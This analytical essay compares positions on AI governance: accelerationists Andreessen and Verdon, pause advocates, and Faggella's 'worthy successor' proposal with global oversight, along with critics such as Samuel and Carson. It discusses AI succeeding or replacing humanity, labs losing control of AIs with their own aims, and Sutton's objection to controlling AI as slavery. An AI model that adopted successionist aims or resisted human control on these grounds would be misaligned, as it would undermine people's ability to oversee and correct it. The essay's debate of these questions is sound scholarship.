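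Andreessen accepts that questioning his opponents' motives does not answer their arguments. It is more useful to ask who would gain from a particular rule. An expensive licensing procedure favors companies with large legal departments. A limit on only the biggest training runs would restrict the leading laboratories first, and it is hard to see what a self-interested supporter would gain from it unless it also kept challengers from catching up.

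### The cost of delay

In the manifesto, Andreessen says that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives" and that letting people die when a suppressed AI would have saved them "is a form of murder". His examples of preventable deaths include those from car crashes and pandemics. He also thinks prosperity depends on rapid technological progress. He argues that only technology can sustain growth, because populations are shrinking in rich countries and natural resources are limited, and that people in a stagnant society start to fight over what there is. Citing the economist William Nordhaus, he says that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of its economic value and everyone else gets the rest.

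Andreessen's best precedent is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but the country never built them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle. Other causes, including cost, surely contributed. But the case shows how caution about a technology can last for decades, so anyone who proposes a pause should say what would end it.

Whether a treaty that delays advanced AI would save more lives than it loses depends partly on how much it lowers the risk of human extinction. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year and that a treaty postpones it by one year. Those 10 million deaths would be a terrible loss, and the treaty's supporters should admit it. But 10 million is 0.125% of the about 8 billion people alive. If the extra year lowers the probability of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points, the treaty saves more lives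 on average than it loses, even without counting future generations.

If a year's delay lowers the risk by less than that, Andreessen is right to oppose the treaty. A six-month pause in which nobody made progress on safety would not lower the risk enough. Calling delay murder doesn't help to decide whether a pause would lower it enough, and the same charge would apply to developers who rushed and killed people. The harm from delay also depends on what a treaty covers. A limit on training new frontier models would leave hospitals free to use existing ones.

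Verdon says that nobody can estimate the reward that humanity would give up by "killing AI in the womb", since AI can improve itself and produce other technologies. That would be a powerful objection to a permanent ban. After a temporary slowdown, most of the reward would still be available, though too late for the people who had died in the meantime.

### Whether rivals would cheat

Near the end of the Manifold episode, one of the documentary's makers asked Verdon whether he would want China to pause frontier development if the United States had paused. Verdon didn't say yes or no. He said that even if the two countries made a deal, "secretly they wouldn't pause", because there is too much to gain. He rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons, which in his view only destroy, whereas intelligence is useful to whoever has it.

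Hsu had earlier argued that controlling AI would require a world government, because if a treaty omitted even Singapore, Singapore would keep building and win. Verdon agreed, and added that such a government would have to police "every person in a basement". Andreessen made the same argument in 2023, writing that AI is only maths and code and that stopping it would take a world government that monitored all computers. His partner Ben Horowitz once told a Biden administration official that regulating AI means regulating maths, according to the summary of a podcast with Horowitz, Diamandis and colleagues (2026).

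Anyone can learn the maths, but a leading model also needs huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. Verdon himself expects progress to level off for a while because there are "only so many nuclear reactors we can build" to power the chips. Inspectors could look for large data centres without having to search basements. This limit would weaken as better methods let developers do more with less hardware, so states could probably enforce a pause of a few years more easily than a permanent ban.

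Whether a state would want to cheat depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. Suppose it values winning at 100, slower progress shared with its rival at 60, and a catastrophe at 0. If its rival holds back, racing is worth 100 × (1 − q), where q is the state's estimate of the probability that racing ends in catastrophe. It would then want to cheat only if q is below 40%.

If the rival races anyway, holding back may no longer make sense, because the state would face much of the danger with no chance of winning. Inspection is therefore essential, so that each side knows what the other is doing. "There's too much upside" is a good prediction about governments that expect to keep the upside. Shared evidence of danger could change that expectation, and accelerationists have given little reason to think it never will.

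In June 2026 the US government banned Anthropic's model Fable. Liron Shapira, who wants governments to prepare for a pause, was pleased, although he thought the official rationale "boneheaded". He thinks the ban shows that pausing AI is possible. Verdon cited the same events as proof that concentrating AI in one company backfires. Shapira is right about a single government and a company under its own laws, but the ban is poor evidence about whether China would keep a treaty.

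Andreessen calls Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all and wants the West to achieve "absolute global dominance" instead, including inside China. This is hard to reconcile with his demand that open-source AI face no regulatory barriers, since Chinese developers can download open models too. It also conflicts with the position of Verdon, who opposes the same treaties but wants capabilities to stay roughly equal so that no country can control the rest. American dominance would create the gap that Verdon considers most dangerous.

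Verdon believes that nobody can stop progress, yet he campaigns against people who want to slow it. The two positions are consistent if a pause would fail in its aim and still do damage, by giving the lead to whoever cheats and leaving behind a powerful enforcement agency. Verdon instead explains his campaign by his belief in "hyperstition", the idea that people steer the world towards whatever they expect, so that an obsession with AI doom makes doom more likely. He created Beff Jezos as a deliberately extreme character to shift opinion, because policy follows opinion, and he says that his side has won "at least for now". He also told his interviewers that the world is "way more steerable than you think". If so, governments could also steer it towards a slowdown, provided enough people came to expect one.

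## Faggella's answer: a successor, but a governed one

Faggella wants governments to choose a direction for AI, which Verdon thinks they can't be trusted to do. Like Verdon, he expects that humans will not always be the most intelligent beings. He argues in *The International Governance of AI* that every species either dies out or evolves into something else, so in the long run the minds in charge will not be human, whatever people decide now. He regards technology as a faster kind of evolution, which people may be able to slow but not stop. But he thinks people can still influence what comes after them and whether they fight a war over it.

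### What makes a successor worthy

Faggella requires a worthy successor to be both highly capable and morally valuable, and a mind could be one without the other. A system that outperformed every human scientist and general might well take over, but it would not be a worthy successor if it had no experiences.

Faggella stresses two traits, consciousness and autopoiesis. Autopoiesis is a biologist's term for the way a living thing produces and maintains itself, and he broadens it to include the ability to keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience.

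Faggella made his case in September 2025 at an invitation-only "Worthy Successor" symposium he held at the New York Academy of Sciences, after holding another in San Francisco earlier that year. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described the talk in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella suggested that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, a flame that humanity happens to be carrying. He asked whether people shouldn't let machines carry it if they could take it much further and feel kinds of bliss that people cannot imagine. He thought it silly to try to preserve the species as it is, and the audience applauded loudly. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there, along with staff of think tanks that help shape US policy on AI.

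Autopoiesis is close to persistence, the standard by which Verdon judges a civilisation. But the two men disagree about consciousness. If an unfeeling system spread across the galaxy and captured the energy of billions of stars, Faggella would say the flame had gone out, even though the system would score extremely well on Verdon's measure.

Consciousness isn't enough, though. A mind in constant agony is conscious, and a blissful one might be cruel to others. Faggella's requirement of moral value presumably excludes both, but then most of the difficulty is in defining moral value. There is also no accepted way to tell whether a machine is conscious.

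### The matrix

Faggella sorts views about the future of AI on a three-by-three grid he calls the Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix. One axis is the future people want as AI becomes more powerful, and the other is how they would try to get there. David Wood and Calum Chace, who interviewed Faggella on their podcast London Futurists, concluded that people who see only accelerationists and doomers miss most of the options.

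The placements in the following table are inferences from what each party has said, and Faggella might draw them differently.

| | Future they want | Method they prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Verdon | Many kinds of mind, including machines with no tie to humanity | Open competition, with AI spread as widely as possible |
| Andreessen | Humans in command, with AI as their tool | Markets with little regulation |
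| Signatories of the 2023 pause letter | No shared position on succession | A moratorium, imposed by governments if necessary |
| Faggella | Posthuman minds that deserve to take over | International agreement on goals and rules |

Verdon is closer to Faggella than to Andreessen about the destination, but he agrees with Andreessen about the method. Supporters of a pause are hard to place on the first axis because one may want to keep humans in charge permanently and another may want to build a better successor. Jaan Tallinn, who funds work on AI safety, argued on The Trajectory for a pause before anyone creates artificial general intelligence (AGI). Faggella could accept that pause and still hope that somebody eventually creates AGI.

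Faggella expects the grid to matter more over time. He uses "political singularity" for the moment when the public realises that the most important political question is whether, and on what conditions, humanity should create an AI with godlike powers.

### What Faggella would govern

Faggella's case for governance begins with psychological egoism, the theory that people always act in what they take to be their own interest. He concludes that, by default, states and companies will race to control AI and mind-enhancing technologies such as brain implants, because whoever wins will have power that nobody can challenge. He thinks a war fought with such technologies might exterminate humanity, and that only a deliberate global effort is likely to prevent the arms race.

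Faggella would give a global governing structure two tasks. The first, steering, is to maintain a "living map" of the futures humanity might move towards, good and bad, with the support of national leaders and the world's population. The second, transparency, is to set standards for lawful development, with an international task force looking for anyone stockpiling the technology, using it aggressively or developing it recklessly. He expects the rules to be far more complicated than nuclear non-proliferation agreements, and to change as the technology does.

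Countries would plan backwards from the distant future. They would first agree on ultimate goals and values, then on which scenarios for the next 100 to 200 years would lead towards them, and then on scenarios for the next 20 to 60 years. Only then would they work out which policies to adopt now. To build the trust this requires, Faggella suggests intergovernmental conferences, youth exchanges, instant translation, more contact between ordinary Americans and Chinese, and more democracy.

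This amounts to an agreed handoff with a standing body to oversee it, which goes well beyond the Paris Call and Guterres's request. The plan has large gaps. Faggella doesn't say who would appoint the body, how countries would vote in it, or what it could do to a state that disobeyed. He also expected extremely powerful AI to become possible between about 2040 and 2060. Progress since then makes those dates look late, and youth exchanges take a generation to change anything.

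### Whether competition would produce such a mind

*The International Governance of AI* never mentions e/acc, so readers have to infer Faggella's reply to Verdon and Andreessen from its general argument. He grants them a lot. He lists, as one challenge to his own plan, the possibility that ungoverned development and the resulting conflict might create a much more capable AI, better able to survive, learn and populate the galaxy. He admits that nobody can tell which path would lead to less suffering. He also concedes that AI is "just code" and so may be impossible to govern openly, much as Andreessen says, and that the technology may move faster than any bureaucracy can.

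He can still deny that the winner of a free competition would be worthy. Competition favours whatever helps a system to win, and nobody knows whether consciousness helps. Suppose that conscious and unconscious systems start out equally common, and that consciousness reduces a system's growth by 2% in each round. After 100 rounds the conscious systems make up about 12% of the total, and after 200 rounds less than 2%. If consciousness gave a 2% advantage instead, the unconscious systems would dwindle at about the same rate. A small difference in either direction could therefore settle the outcome. When Verdon and bayeslord wrote that "zombie" intelligences would lose, they assumed that consciousness helps.

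A governing body would be just as ignorant at first. But it could make developers wait while researchers looked for a test of machine consciousness, whereas a company that waits alone loses the race. The value of waiting depends on whether anyone can find such a test, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can.

Faggella also has a partial answer to the charge that coordination means stagnation. He wants a treaty to guide humanity towards something beyond itself, so a world frozen in its present form would fail by his own standard. His laws and his map of the future are supposed to change continually. But Verdon's doubts about who would end up running such an institution still apply. A body strong enough to deter reckless development everywhere could also obstruct careful development, and Faggella names no date or condition that would oblige it to let a successor go ahead.

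Faggella warns that whoever dominates these technologies may rule the last human empire, which is close to Verdon's fear of a singleton, a single group that controls everything. Verdon would respond by spreading AI widely, while Faggella would have the rivals agree on terms before anyone wins. Faggella's plan fails if the strongest states refuse to join, and Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, considers cooperation on AI nearly impossible at present. It expects that durable governance may come only after a crisis has made inaction worse than agreement. Waiting for a crisis might be tolerable for most harms, since countries often write safety rules after accidents. But if the crisis is that the wrong successor has taken over, humans may be in no position to negotiate.

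### Who would judge

The definition of a worthy successor leaves open whose approval counts. Faggella says there is no universal right answer about values and that agreement on ultimate goals is probably impossible. This admission is awkward because the first step of his plan is to agree on ultimate goals.

His own guests seem to want different successors. Judging by their episode titles, the neuroscientist and inventor Jeff Hawkins wants an AGI that preserves knowledge, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach wants one that plays "the longest games", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wants one that "saves room for us". A machine could preserve everything humans ever learned and still leave no room for humans. The rest of the world would surely disagree more than these guests, who were willing to spend an hour or so discussing what should come after humanity.

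Samuel thinks the average person would probably find the symposium's answers repugnant. If so, Faggella's wish for the support of the world's population may defeat his purpose, because a body that answered to the public might veto every successor. If it didn't answer to the public, a few officials and experts would decide everyone else's fate. The laboratories would have a strong motive to capture such a body, since the one whose system passed would gain more than any company has ever gained from a regulator. They would also supply much of the evidence about their own systems.

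Faggella tells his readers to accept that all people are selfish, "including ourselves", and to find an international order that hedges against this selfishness, but he doesn't describe one. Selfish governments would also have a strong motive to avoid a war that would destroy them, but hardly any motive to care whether the minds of the distant future flourish. His premises therefore support an agreement against reckless racing much better than they support a joint search for a worthy successor.

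The judges would have an easier task if the question of values were left partly open. A newsletter essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a case for handing off to reflective AIs, which would revise their values after careful philosophical argument. It argues that a world locked into something like present human values would probably miss almost all the value it could have had. With reflective AIs, the judges would need only to recognise good reasoning, without knowing its conclusions beforehand, but a system that had learned to sound thoughtful could still fool them.

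### Sutton and Goertzel against control

Some people who share Faggella's hopes for posthuman minds don't want anyone to govern their arrival. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which AI systems learn by trial and error), appeared on The Trajectory in August 2024 in an episode called "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, he calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe. He recommends "decentralized cooperation" and warns against centralised control based on fear. He also has a moral objection. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical.

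Faggella can accept much of this. He agrees that nobody can stop the process, but people who lack full control over something may still influence it, as parents influence their children. The point about slavery is serious if the systems have experiences, and it would count against keeping a conscious mind locked up for years of tests. It has less force against deciding beforehand which minds to create, since a mind that nobody has built yet isn't a slave. Decentralised cooperation also differs from the competition Verdon wants. A treaty between independent states might count as decentralised cooperation, though Faggella's global task force probably would not.

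Ben Goertzel, who runs the AI company SingularityNET and has worked on AGI for decades, objects on practical grounds. The Trajectory's *Ben Goertzel*, from April 2024, is subtitled "Regulating AGI May Do More Harm Than Good". Regulation may do harm, and Faggella's own list of challenges includes some of the ways. But whether it does more harm than good depends on the alternative, which Faggella thinks is an arms race that could end in extinction. Someone who expects the race to be fairly safe has good reason to side with Goertzel.

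### Whether AI should stay a tool

At the New York symposium, Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, rejected the event's premise. He said he wanted AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing" and that this was still possible. Faggella told Carson he was brave to come, since this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

Samuel also opposes handing the world to machines, but on different grounds. In the Vox article, Samuel argues that value is always value to someone, that there is no cosmic vantage point for ranking species, and that humans are valuable to themselves. This is a good reply to anyone who would sacrifice humanity for a higher cosmic total. It doesn't show that AI must remain a tool, because a conscious machine would also be someone to whom things mattered. Samuel is also open to humans changing. Samuel criticises humanists who locate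 all value in people's present traits, since the species has always been changing itself, and calls for a new humanism that offers a way to judge which changes to welcome.

*Why I am not a successionist* distinguishes welcome change from replacement with a story about chimpanzees. If the chimps' descendants gradually become something like humans, the chimps have had successors of their own. Suppose instead that the chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over. This is a loss for the chimps even if the llamas are better. The essay makes one exception, that a worthy AI successor would be worth trying to build if human extinction were almost inevitable.

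Having successors descended from humans may not protect most people, however. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many technologists who reject succession by AI still want posthumans to displace the human species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. A biologist whom Samuel met after the symposium hoped that people would merge with AI and expected only a select group to make the transition. Whether the new rulers had human ancestors would matter little to everyone outside that group.

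Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI alignment, suggested on The Trajectory that "worthy successor" could instead mean a wiser civilisation. AI would be a set of tools that helped people think more clearly and become better philosophers. That satisfies Carson's demand for now and leaves the decision about posthuman minds to people better equipped to make it.

Carson's option needs global coordination too. If any laboratory built a powerful AI with aims of its own and lost control of it, AI would no longer be just a tool for anyone. Andreessen avoids the problem only by denying that AI can have aims. People who think it can, and who want humans to stay in charge, need a permanent agreement, whereas Faggella's could end once a worthy successor existed.
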